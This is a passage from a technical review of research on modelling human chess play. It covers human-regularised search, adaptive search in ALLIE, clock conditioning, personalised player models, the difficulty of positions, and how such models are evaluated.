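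The constant c controls how closely the search follows the human policy. Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time, but playouts put the average result at −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. If those averages stay fixed, 50 playouts divide roughly as follows:

| c | Playouts for A | Playouts for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 36% |
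| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% |

With c at 10 the search barely changes what people do, and with c at 0.5 it nearly ignores them. In mathematical terms, the search approximates the policy π that maximises

Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ D(π, P)

The sum is the expected result of playing π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the human policy P and is zero if the two are identical. The weight λ grows with c and shrinks as the number of playouts grows, so a longer search departs further from human play unless the developer raises c.

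Jacob and colleagues found that a mild search made programs both stronger and more human, though one might expect any such search to make them less human. They added 50 playouts to three Maia networks and to a network they had trained on games by professional Go players. The table gives the percentage of moves each version predicted correctly.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
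|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

For 1100-rated players, the best search setting raised prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while a freer search lowered it by several. For 1900-rated players, the best setting allowed a freer search and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. This is consistent with stronger players calculating more and responding to smaller differences between moves. Search improved each Maia network's predictions even more for players rated above its own band, so adding search to a model of 1500-rated play somewhat resembles how people improve.

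Jacob and colleagues then had each version with search play 1,000 games against the same network without search, with both sides sampling their moves. Some settings won more than 90% of the games while still predicting human moves better than the network without search did. A 90% score corresponds to an advantage of about 380 rating points, roughly the gain that the 1900 network needed. Jacob and colleagues did not test the settings against people, so they could not say which one would match a 1900-rated player.

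The approach also works in games with hidden information, where ordinary tree search is unsound. In Hanabi, whose players see everyone's cards except their own, Jacob and colleagues added a similar penalty to a different search method. The resulting method predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation alone and scored much higher.

### Searching for as long as a person would think

AlphaZero does the same amount of search on every move, while people reply instantly to a capture and then spend half their time on one difficult decision. Zhang and colleagues made ALLIE search more on moves that people would think about for longer. ALLIE predicts the human thinking time in seconds, and the number of playouts is that time multiplied by a constant and rounded down. They set the constant so that ALLIE averages 50 playouts a move.

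If the average predicted time were four seconds, the constant would be 12.5. A recapture that takes people one second would get 12 playouts, and a critical decision that takes 12 seconds would get 150. Zhang and colleagues also raise c with the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps the influence of the human policy constant. They considered running the search for a set time instead, but the program's strength would then depend on the computer's speed.

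To test this method they put five programs on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them over several weeks.

- **Maia** used whichever of the nine networks was closest to the player's rating.
- **The sampled policy** was ALLIE without search, set to the opponent's rating, with moves drawn at temperature 1.
- **The greedy version** was ALLIE without search, set to a rating of 2500, with top-move play.
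- **Fixed search** added 50 playouts to every move of the sampled policy.
- **Adaptive search** averaged 50 playouts but divided them according to predicted thinking time.

Zhang and colleagues measured the programs by skill calibration error. They sorted the games into groups 200 rating points wide by the human player's rating, and estimated the rating at which the program performed in each group. This estimate starts from the average rating of the people in the group and adds or subtracts an amount for the program's score, following a table from FIDE. A score of 50% adds nothing and a score of 75% adds 193 points. For a group B,

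SCE(B) = | program's performance in B − average rating of the people in B |

A program that wins half its games in every group has an error of zero.

| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Sampled policy | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy version | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
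| Fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The sampled policy was well matched with weak players but far too weak for strong ones. Against players rated above 2400 it scored 11%. If every bad move lost an otherwise even 40-move game, as in the earlier calculation, one bad move in about 27 would produce that score. Maia's score at the top was similar, at 12.5%. At the bottom, Maia performed about 150 points above its opponents, a much smaller committee effect than the 500 points in *ChessArena*. Differences in the opponents, the speed of play and the method of choosing moves could all account for the gap.

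The greedy version isn't a test of top-move play alone, because Zhang and colleagues also set it to 2500 against every opponent. Against 1100-rated players it would have been too strong with either method of choosing moves. A performance 700 points above the opposition also means a score of about 98%, and a handful of games could move such an estimate by a hundred points. Against 2500-rated players, the sampled policy was set to about the same rating, so the two programs differed mainly in how they chose moves. Top-move play performed 124 points better there but still fell 240 points short. Avoiding unlikely moves therefore closed only about a third of the gap, and the rest presumably came from positions where the move ALLIE rated most likely was itself a mistake.

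Adaptive search closed the gap, performing 210 points better than fixed search against the strongest players with the same amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deeper search at critical moments. Both kinds of search matched people's moves 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the policy alone, so the extra strength did not make the moves less human by that measure. The advantage in move matching appeared only at ratings of 2300 and above.

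Adaptive search was too strong for 1100-rated players by about 95 points, the size of its worst error, and the sampled policy came closer to their level. A developer could use less search against weak opponents, which would also fit the finding by Jacob and colleagues that search helps little in predicting the moves of 1100-rated players. Another approach, covered in a later section, guides the search with an estimate of strength.

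Some of the remaining error is noise. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight groups, each program would have about 190 games per group, and even a perfectly matched program would show a mean error of around 20 points. Skill calibration error also measures only results, and a program can match people's results without making decisions the way they do.

The people in the study knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected both how they played and what they thought of it. In a survey after the games, 28.9% strongly agreed that ALLIE was humanlike, against 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play, against 27.5% for Maia. Players repeatedly complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses in positions with only one reasonable move. A player rated 2038 who had faced the sampled policy wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come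 out of nowhere". Yet ALLIE's move-matching accuracy rises towards the end of a game. This is consistent with the complaints, because players remember a few terrible moves that hardly affect an average over thousands of positions.

### Whether better predictors will still need search

ALLIE needed search to match strong players partly because its policy was weak at that level. Maia-3 does not search, but its move-matching accuracy is 1.2 percentage points higher than that of ALLIE with search, and its lead is largest for very strong players. Monroe and colleagues argue that earlier work used search to make up for weak models of human play.

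Other evidence suggests that some calculation is still missing. Carlson added Stockfish's scores to Maia-3's human policy, whereas ALLIE's search relies entirely on results predicted from human games. To isolate the effect of the scores, Carlson trained pairs of models on the same games, one with the scores and one without. The scores reduced the negative log-likelihood by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% above 3000. The reduction was largest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top choice failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it. In these positions, a program that plays from Maia-3's policy alone would be most likely to lose a game that a strong person would not.

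A similar experiment in Go gave no gain for strong amateurs and a gain of about 2% for professionals. The gain was about the same for games from 2014 and 2015 as for games from 2025, so it does not come from professionals memorising the moves of modern Go programs.

Both papers measured predictions, and ALLIE's policy showed that good predictions do not guarantee good results in games. Since Carlson's method helped so little below 2800, Maia-3 might match 2500-rated players without search, though ALLIE's policy fell more than 350 points short at that level and there is little evidence for Maia-3. Games between Maia-3's sampled policy and 2500-rated players would test this.

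## What averaging over players and conditions hides

A model can give every move the right probability and still play games unlike those of any real player. Its probabilities are averages over everyone with a given rating, and over every condition that isn't one of its inputs. If those players or conditions differ, the average may not match any of them.

Suppose that half the players in a rating band blunder on 2% of their moves and half on 10%. Both halves can earn the same rating if the careful players lose more through small inaccuracies. The band's average is 6%, and a well-trained model that samples its moves will blunder at that rate. Over a game of 40 moves, this gives:

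| | Blunders per game | Games free of blunders |
|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 0.8 | 44.6% |
| Careless half | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| Whole band | 2.4 | 23.0% |
| Model with a 6% chance on every move | 2.4 | 8.4% |

The model gets the average number of blunders per game right but produces little more than a third as many blunder-free games as real players do. In effect, it picks a new member of the band for every move, whereas a real game has the same player throughout. By Bayes' rule, someone who has played 20 moves without a blunder has an 85% chance of belonging to the careful half, which lowers the expected blunder rate on their next move from 6% to 3.2%.

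A model that receives the whole game as input, as ALLIE does, could learn to adjust its predictions to how well a player has played so far. Maia-3 receives only the current position and the seven before it, which give little evidence of how well someone is playing. The difference would hardly show in move-matching accuracy, because a start without mistakes rarely changes which move is most probable. Averaging over players and conditions also causes the committee effect, in which always playing the model's most probable move produces stronger play than that of the people it imitates.

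### The clock

Most models of human chess don't take the clock as an input, and several teams also exclude moves made in time trouble, which Monroe and colleagues consider noisier.

Dziwniel and Lu tested how withholding clock information affects a model. They trained two networks of about 23 million parameters, using Maia-3's design, for a million steps on the same 1.8 billion positions. One network received four extra tokens alongside the 64 for the squares. These gave the time control, each player's remaining time, and the time spent on the last eight half-moves. The other received constant values in their place. The test positions came from May 2026, after all the training games.

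| Time left, as a share of the starting time | Accuracy with clock | Accuracy without | Gain in points | People's average thinking time | Predicted with clock | Predicted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% (critical) | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |
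| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 | | | |

The overall gain of 0.73 points looks small because only about 3% of the positions were in critical time. When Dziwniel and Lu trained three more pairs of networks for a quarter as long, the gain was again larger in critical time, averaging 2.36 points against 0.61 overall, and every network with a clock beat every network without one. The gain also rose with skill, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players manage their time more deliberately, so the clock changes their moves in ways that are easier to learn.

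People's hurried moves follow patterns a model can learn, which counts against the idea that they are close to random. The network with a clock matched 59% of the moves made in critical time and 55% of those made with over half the time left. This does not mean that haste makes people more predictable, because the two sets of positions differ. The second includes the openings, and the first presumably has more endgames with few legal moves.

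Tarun Kumar S reports a larger effect. In Otter, a model of rapid games, adding the time control and the clock to a version that already used move history raised accuracy by 2.38 points, and by at least 2 points in each of 11 rating bands. This is surprising because rapid players are seldom as short of time as bullet players. But the version of Otter without history or clock was weak, matching only 47.6% of moves, so the clock may have supplied information that a better network would get from the board, such as how far the game has progressed. Dziwniel and Lu's pair started from a much stronger design and is probably the better guide to what the clock adds.

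For a program that plays against people, the quality of its moves matters more than its prediction accuracy. Moves sampled from the clock-blind network were too weak when people had plenty of time and too strong when they had little. People lost an average of 60 centipawns a move with ample time and 136 in critical time, when the network lost 14.9 fewer than they did. It had learned one compromise for all clock states. Averaged over all positions, the two errors would partly cancel, so the network could look better matched to people than it was at either extreme. The network that was given the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of people in critical time, which is inside the margin of error.

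People in time trouble also face different positions from people with time to think, so these comparisons mix the effect of the clock with the effect of the board. To separate them, Dziwniel and Lu took 183,426 positions in which the player was short of time. They kept the boards fixed and changed only the clock inputs, which cover the time left and recent thinking times.

| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
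|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with a clock, given the real clock | 11.4% |
| Network without a clock | 9.5% |
| Network with a clock, given a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

Changing only the clock inputs removed 2.4 of the network's 11.4 points, or about a fifth of the blunders it predicted. The rest remained even with a comfortable clock, so the network would also predict most time-trouble blunders for unhurried players in the same positions.

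Dziwniel and Lu say the clock caused the blunders, which goes a little further than their evidence. They changed the clock only for a network, not for the players. The network learned how people play with plenty of time from players who had it, and these may be different people from those who habitually run short. A player who is always in time trouble might not improve by the same amount as the network if given an extra minute.

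The experiment does answer Tarun Kumar S's claim about Otter, that any model trained on human games will predict too few blunders because blunders are rare. This is true of a model's most probable move but need not be true of its probabilities. The network with a clock sampled its moves from its probabilities and came within 0.2 points of people's blunder rate.

Filtering out time trouble also affects the accuracy figures that developers report. Dziwniel and Lu ran two networks on three versions of their test set: the released 79-million-parameter Maia-3 and a network of the same size that they had trained with clock inputs.

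| Test positions | Number | Maia-3 | Network with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without openings or time trouble | 515,927 | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| All blitz | 721,907 | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| All speeds | 1,485,359 | 55.45% | 56.79% |

Maia-3's accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, although the model had not changed. By subtraction, it matched about 56.0% of the blitz moves that its developers' filters remove and 54.0% of the moves at other speeds, most of which are bullet. The network with a clock matched 56.9% and 56.0% of the same two groups of moves. So most of the drop came from kinds of games that Maia-3 had never trained on, and a smaller part came from openings and time trouble in blitz.

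In critical time, the larger network led Maia-3 by 4.9 points. The two systems also differ in their training data, so Dziwniel and Lu tested how much of this lead came from the clock by giving their network clock readings from random positions at the same time control. This removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points.

A program without a clock input could lose on time, because if it paced itself by its own predictions, it would take three seconds over moves that people play in one. It would also judge positions badly, because a player with a winning position and two seconds left may well lose. The network with a clock predicted the result of the game correctly 64.9% of the time, against 60.8% without. Programs such as ALLIE use predicted results in their search, so this error would also affect the moves they choose.

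### The individual

Two players with the same rating and the same time left still differ in lasting ways. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, measured these differences by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a narrower set of data. For each of 400 people, they trained a copy of the Maia network for 1900-rated players on that person's games, then tested it on other games by the same person, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game.

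| Games the person had played | Nearest of the nine Maia networks | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With enough games, the personal networks gained 4 to 5 points. They kept their lead throughout the game, and by the thirtieth half-move almost no test position had occurred in the training games, so the gain did not come only from memorised openings. With only 1,000 games they did worse than the general network, probably because they overfitted.

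The personal networks can also identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all 400 networks on them, and named the player whose network matched the most moves. They were right 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 95% without the first ten half-moves and to 55% without the first thirty, so players' openings help a good deal in identifying them.

A gap of a few percentage points in move matching is enough to identify a player's own network over many moves. Suppose that network matches 55% of the player's moves and each other player's network matches 50%. Over 3,000 moves, the player's own network should match about 1,650 and the others about 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 27. Players whose most likely moves are usually the same can therefore play recognisably different chess over a hundred games.

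People's mistakes identified them at least as well as their other moves did. Given only blunders, the method identified the right player 98.9% of the time. About 35% of moves were counted as blunders, several times the rate in other studies, so the category probably includes many ordinary errors. A simpler method that used only each move's centipawn loss was right 1.4% of the time, against 0.25% for guessing. People are therefore much easier to identify by the particular wrong moves they choose than by the size of their errors. A model fitted to a whole rating band captures the typical size of the errors but mixes together the habits of thousands of people.

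Training a separate network for each person is too expensive for a large website. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained one shared network with 32 sets of small adjustments and gave each player a list of 256 numbers that controls how to mix them. This worked for 47,864 players, and it identified people from 100 games with 94.4% accuracy. It correctly predicted between 45% and 69% of moves, depending on the player. Part of that range must come from differences in skill, but a coach cannot tell from a group's average accuracy how predictable a given student will be.

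#### Learning a player from 20 games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played the 5,000 games that fine-tuning needs, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2, which has one embedding for each of 11 rating bands, and adapts it in two stages.

In the first stage they pick very active players from every band as prototypes, give each one a personal embedding, and continue training the whole network on these players' games. This teaches the network to respond to differences between people, when before it had only needed to respond to differences between bands. In the second stage, a separate network uses a few games from a new player to identify which prototypes that player's moves most resemble. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings, and further training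 adjusts only that embedding.

| Method | Accuracy from 20 games | Accuracy from 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using the rating only | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a fitted personal embedding | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Twenty games were enough for a gain of 1.8 points, and using 500 games added less than half a point more. The prototypes helped most when data was scarce. However, the test players were regulars whose records the researchers had cut short, so 20 games may not be enough for real newcomers, whose play is still changing.

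#### Separating style from strength

A personal embedding can improve predictions by capturing a player's habits, or just by correcting an inaccurate rating. Maia4All's embeddings contain a lot of information about strength. When Tang and colleagues plotted them, the embeddings formed a line from weak players to strong ones.

Carlson tried to keep the two apart in Matilda, the system described above that adds Stockfish's scores to Maia-3's policy. Maia-3 already receives the rating, and Carlson froze it before fitting 32 numbers for each player, so those numbers should mainly describe what the rating leaves unexplained. As a check, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from their 32 numbers with a linear formula, which explained 12% of the variance among club players and 16% among those rated above 2500. When Carlson started each player's numbers from prototypes, as Maia4All does, the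 figure rose to 48%. These are lower limits on how much information about strength the numbers contain, because a linear formula could miss a more complicated relationship.

Knowing the player helped most at the bottom of the scale, reducing the negative log-likelihood by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, compared with 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Weak players' moves look inconsistent partly because different weak players have different habits. Still, 1.39% is small, so either most of the inconsistency is real or 32 numbers cannot capture much of a person's habits.

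Carlson's results also show that fitting to a new player takes about 60 moves to break even. Ten moves made the predictions worse, and 500 reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.94%. Starting from prototypes gave a gain of 0.81% before any fitting, but it mixed playing strength back in with style. That would suit a developer who only wants better predictions, but not someone who wants to study style.

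The benefit of modelling individual style also depends on the time left. Conditioning on the player's identity reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.6% when players had more than a minute left, but raised it by 0.3% when they had under ten seconds. Players at the same rating may become more alike when short of time, or they may stay different but depart from the habits they show when they have more time.

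Models are harder to personalise to very strong players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains in early attempts with grandmasters. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted new Maia-2 embeddings for 16 famous players, including Kasparov and Fischer, but average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. When they added a search, accuracy fell to 26.3%.

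The search made the programs more like the players by another measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues converted each move into a point on a map that groups similar moves, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the player and the program landed in each. The search cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical. But this comparison pools moves from all positions, so a program can produce the right overall mix of moves while playing them in the wrong positions. That is probably much of what happened, since accuracy fell by 19 points. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may partly come from the search smoothing out the distribution.

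#### When two models of people meet

If models capture individual players, a model of one player should play realistically against a model of another. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested this with eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna fitted each player's model only on games against people outside the group, and held back all 1,609 games the eight had played against one another. The models then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs, and Hanna compared these with the real games.

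The measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. If two players draw 60% of their games and win 20% each, while their models draw 50% and win 25% each, the distance is (10 + 5 + 5)/2 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Hanna built the models in two ways, either by replacing the player's rating embedding with a personal one or by adjusting the probabilities of the five most likely moves.

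| Method | Distance in results, generic models | Distance in results, personal models | Distance in openings, generic models | Distance in openings, personal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Adjusting the top five moves | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.555 | 0.437 |

The first method made the results somewhat more realistic and barely changed the openings, and the second did the reverse. For the openings, Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight names. Under the second method, the correct assignment gave the closest match, so the improvement depended on who the players were, not on a general effect of personalising.

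Much of the remaining distance comes from small samples. Each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games, and even a perfect model would differ from so few games by chance. In Hanna's simulations, this chance distance was about 0.11 for results and between 0.32 and 0.38 for openings. The chance distance was lower for the second method's personal models than for the generic ones, so part of the apparent gain in openings comes from the measure itself. The rest of the distance could come from the individual models, which never resign or agree to a draw, or from how these particular people prepare for each other. Hanna's data cannot separate these explanations.

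### The position

The position a player faces often predicts a mistake better than the player's rating or time on the clock does. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) showed this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* for endgames with at most six pieces on the board, which computers have solved. They could therefore define a blunder without engine scores, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards. They applied this definition to 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on FICS, another chess server, and to 880,000 from games between elite players.

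To measure difficulty, they used blunder potential, the share of the legal moves that are blunders. If a player has ten legal moves and four of them throw away the win, it is 0.4, which is also how often someone choosing at random would go wrong. People do much better than that. A simple formula roughly fits their error rates by supposing that a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. If the blunder potential is β, the chance of a blunder is then

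β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the elite players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Elite players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

An elite player in a dangerous position is more likely to err than an amateur in a safe one. In the actual games, players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential affected the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points. Blunder potential also usually mattered more than the time remaining, since the error rate changed little until fewer than about ten seconds were left.

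Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which decisions would be blunders, using a data set in which exactly half were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based only on the difficulty of the position were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding the ratings and the time to the difficulty did not raise the accuracy above 75%.

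Skill still matters, but differences between positions hide its effect when a data set mixes many of them. To remove those differences, Anderson and colleagues took 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders and made predictions separately for each one. Predictions based only on the player's rating were right 62% of the time, and those based only on the time left were right 54% of the time.

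On average, players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position. Presumably those who recognised the right move played it quickly, while those who were unsure took their time. It would be misleading to conclude from this average that thinking less reduces blunders.

In some common positions, rating made no difference to the error rate, and in a few, stronger players erred more often. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show of stronger players erring more, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the errors were not gambles for a better result. The cause is unknown. A model that forces the blunder rate to fall with rating in every position would get these cases wrong. Current models let rating affect each position differently, so they can represent these cases if they are trained on enough similar games.

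Stronger players may also reach different positions, which can distort a comparison between rating bands. In an invented example, 1900-rated players make 60% of their moves in difficult positions, and they blunder on 10% of their moves in difficult positions and 1% in easy ones. The 1500-rated players make 20% of their moves in difficult positions, and they blunder on 15% of their moves in difficult positions and 2% in easy ones. The stronger group's overall blunder rate is 6.4% and the weaker group's is 4.6%, although the stronger group is better in both kinds of position. In the real data the overall blunder rate falls with rating, but a chart of blunders against rating could still understate or overstate how much skill helps. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether strong players deliberately steer their opponents into dangerous positions.

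### Which figures by rating hold up

A rating band's average blunder rate, its average centipawn loss and the share of its players who choose a certain move are all averages over single moves. Hidden differences between players do not bias these averages, because they still correctly describe the group as a whole. They hold for games with the same mix of players, speeds, clocks and positions as the data, so a figure like "1500-rated players blunder on 6% of moves" should come with at least the time control and how moves made in time trouble were treated. A model that samples its moves reproduces these averages.

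Comparisons between rating bands are safe only if both bands face the same positions with the same time left. A model can help because a researcher can run it at 1500 and 1900 on the same positions, which game records rarely allow. Its predictions are less reliable for positions that one group rarely reaches, such as those that follow a beginner's mistake in a 1900-rated player's game.

The least trustworthy figures are those that depend on several moves by the same person, such as the share of games without a blunder, the length of winning streaks, and how much players in a band differ. In the example at the start of this section, real players and the model both average 2.4 blunders per game, but the standard deviation is 2.2 for the players and 1.5 for the model. A teacher who relied on the model would overestimate how unusual a student's five-blunder game was for the band, because games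 with five or more blunders make up about 19% of real games but only 9% of the model's.

A simulation can avoid much of this error by picking one of the fitted player embeddings at random before each game, keeping it until the game ends, and letting the clock run down as it does for people. In the two-group example, this brings the share of clean games back to 23%. For real players, it would recover only the differences that the embeddings capture, which are still a small part of what distinguishes one person from another.

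## Testing whether the model is faithful

Every score for a model of human play leaves something out, so developers need several. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests to run, which measure how well the model predicts moves in recorded games, then examine the moves the model would play itself, and finish with games against people.

### Accuracy on later games, and its ceiling

The first test is move-matching accuracy on games played after the last training game. Dziwniel and Lu used games from May 2026, which meet this condition. Before scoring Maia-3 on them, they ran it on its developers' test set and got the published 57.1%, which suggests they were running it correctly. On the new games, filtered in the same way, it scored 57.46%. The two sets have different mixes of ratings, so the small rise means little, but a model that had memorised its training games would probably have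 done worse on the new ones.

Whether 57% is good depends on the highest score possible. A model with exactly the right probabilities would always predict the most popular move, so its accuracy would be

ceiling = average over positions of max p(m | s, r, r′)

where the maximum is over the legal moves m. Tang and colleagues say that the ceiling is far below 100% but give no figure.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling on a model's move-prediction accuracy from positions that many players have reached, by measuring how often they chose the most popular move. With few players, this estimate is too high. Suppose people are evenly split between two moves, so the true ceiling is 50%. If three players reach the position, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of them do. The most popular move's average share is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. A better method is to find the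 most popular move in half of the games and measure how often people play it in the other half. This estimate is slightly low, because the most popular move in the first half is sometimes not the true favourite, so the true ceiling should lie between the two estimates.

The positions that recur are also not typical, because many of them are openings, which the tests leave out. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* examined 26 much-played opening positions and found that a few moves were very popular and that popularity then fell roughly exponentially. If each move is half as popular as the one before it, the most popular move gets 50% of the choices, and if each is a third as popular, it gets 67%. The ceiling therefore depends on how steeply popularity falls, which could easily differ between middlegames and openings.

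A ceiling also applies only to a given set of inputs. Extra information, such as earlier moves, the clock or a player's past games, can raise the average share of the most common move but never lower it. Move history alone added 5.24 points in Tarun Kumar S's Otter. A model that uses such inputs can therefore legitimately beat a ceiling computed from the position and ratings. If a model without these extra inputs beats that ceiling, the most likely explanation is that test games leaked into the training data.

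### Log loss and perplexity

Accuracy depends only on each position's most probable move. Suppose people play one move 60% of the time and four others 10% each. Model A gives exactly those probabilities. Model B gives the favourite 95% and the others 1.25% each. Both score 60%, but their average log losses differ:

A: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 1.23

B: −0.6 ln 0.95 − 0.4 ln 0.0125 = 1.78

Raising e to the cross-entropy losses of A and B gives perplexities of 3.4 and 5.95. No model could do better than A on these moves, because its loss of 1.23 comes entirely from the variety in people's choices. B's loss is 0.56 higher, which is the KL divergence between people's probabilities and B's.

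Top-five accuracy, the share of moves played that are among the model's five most probable, is a weaker remedy. Otter scores 90.95%, but the measure wouldn't distinguish A from B, since both would score 100%.

Log loss has drawbacks too. Its best possible value is as hard to estimate as the accuracy ceiling, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same positions. A few surprising moves can dominate it, since one move that the model gave a probability of 0.0001 adds as much to the total as 19 moves that it gave 0.62. It also doesn't show which probabilities are wrong. A tester can check them in groups, for example by collecting all the moves that the model rated at about 10% and seeing whether people played about a tenth of them. Tang and colleagues ran this kind of check on Maia-2's predictions of game results, sorting them into 100 bins, and the same method works for moves.

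### The objection that accuracy ignores human variability

In 2026, Sogliuzzo and colleagues argued that move accuracy penalises the natural variability of human choice and ignores how consistently a model behaves over many games. They are right about the first point, because accuracy favours always playing the most likely move over sampling, even from perfect probabilities. But log loss avoids this problem by giving the best score to the model with the right probabilities. They chose not to rely on probabilities because those from a program with search aren't directly comparable with those from a network alone.

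They proposed a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D is the KL divergence. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Models A and B above have a divergence of 0.14.

The divergence measure from the previous section compares how often a player and a program make moves of each of 225 kinds. Sogliuzzo and colleagues checked that it can tell people apart by applying it to the games of 16 champions. The divergence was at most 0.069 between different sets of games by the same champion, and at least 0.101 between different champions. The fine-tuned network with search had an average divergence of 0.101 from the player it imitated, so by this measure it was typically about as far from its target as the two most similar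 champions are from each other.

In the comparison of programs, the networks without search always played their most probable move, which removed the variability that the measure was supposed to credit. The comparison lacked a control that sampled moves from the fine-tuned network, so it is unclear whether search made the play more like the champion's or just more varied. Comparing distributions one position at a time, as the study of 26 openings did, would also catch a program that plays the right kinds of move in the wrong positions, but it requires positions that recur.

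### Targeting

A model should predict the moves of 1300-rated players best when it is set to 1300. Each of the original Maia networks was most accurate on players near its own rating band, though often slightly above it, partly because some groups of players are easier to predict than others.

Comparing different settings on the same players avoids that problem, because a perfect model would do at least as well at the right setting as at any other. The table makes this comparison with figures from Tang and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy, then perplexity (lower is better).

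| Network | Players below 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5%, 5.05 | 49.1%, 5.56 | 45.9%, 6.01 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8%, 4.98 | 52.6%, 5.31 | 50.8%, 5.50 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5%, 4.44 | 52.3%, 4.71 | 53.2%, 4.86 |

The network trained on the players most similar to a group has the highest accuracy for that group, but the 1900 network has the lowest perplexity for every group, including players below 1600.

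The two measures use different test positions, which may explain the conflict. The perplexity figures use positions with recorded engine evaluations, which probably come mostly from games that somebody chose to analyse. Or the weaker networks may put too much probability on their top-ranked moves, as model B does. Running both measures on the same positions would separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the evidence that the Maia networks are well targeted applies to their top choices but not to their probabilities.

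How well a model targets the opponent's rating should be tested separately, on games between players of different ratings. Tang and colleagues built a test set with up to 100,000 positions for each pairing of rating bands, and Maia-2 was more accurate than the 1100 and 1900 networks on almost every pairing.

### Coherence across ratings

A model's rating settings can be right on average and still give erratic predictions in a single position. Tang and colleagues test for this by holding the position fixed and changing the rating. They call the model's predictions for a position monotonic if the probability of the best move rises with every increase in rating, and transitional if the model predicts a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above that.

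| | Players below 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
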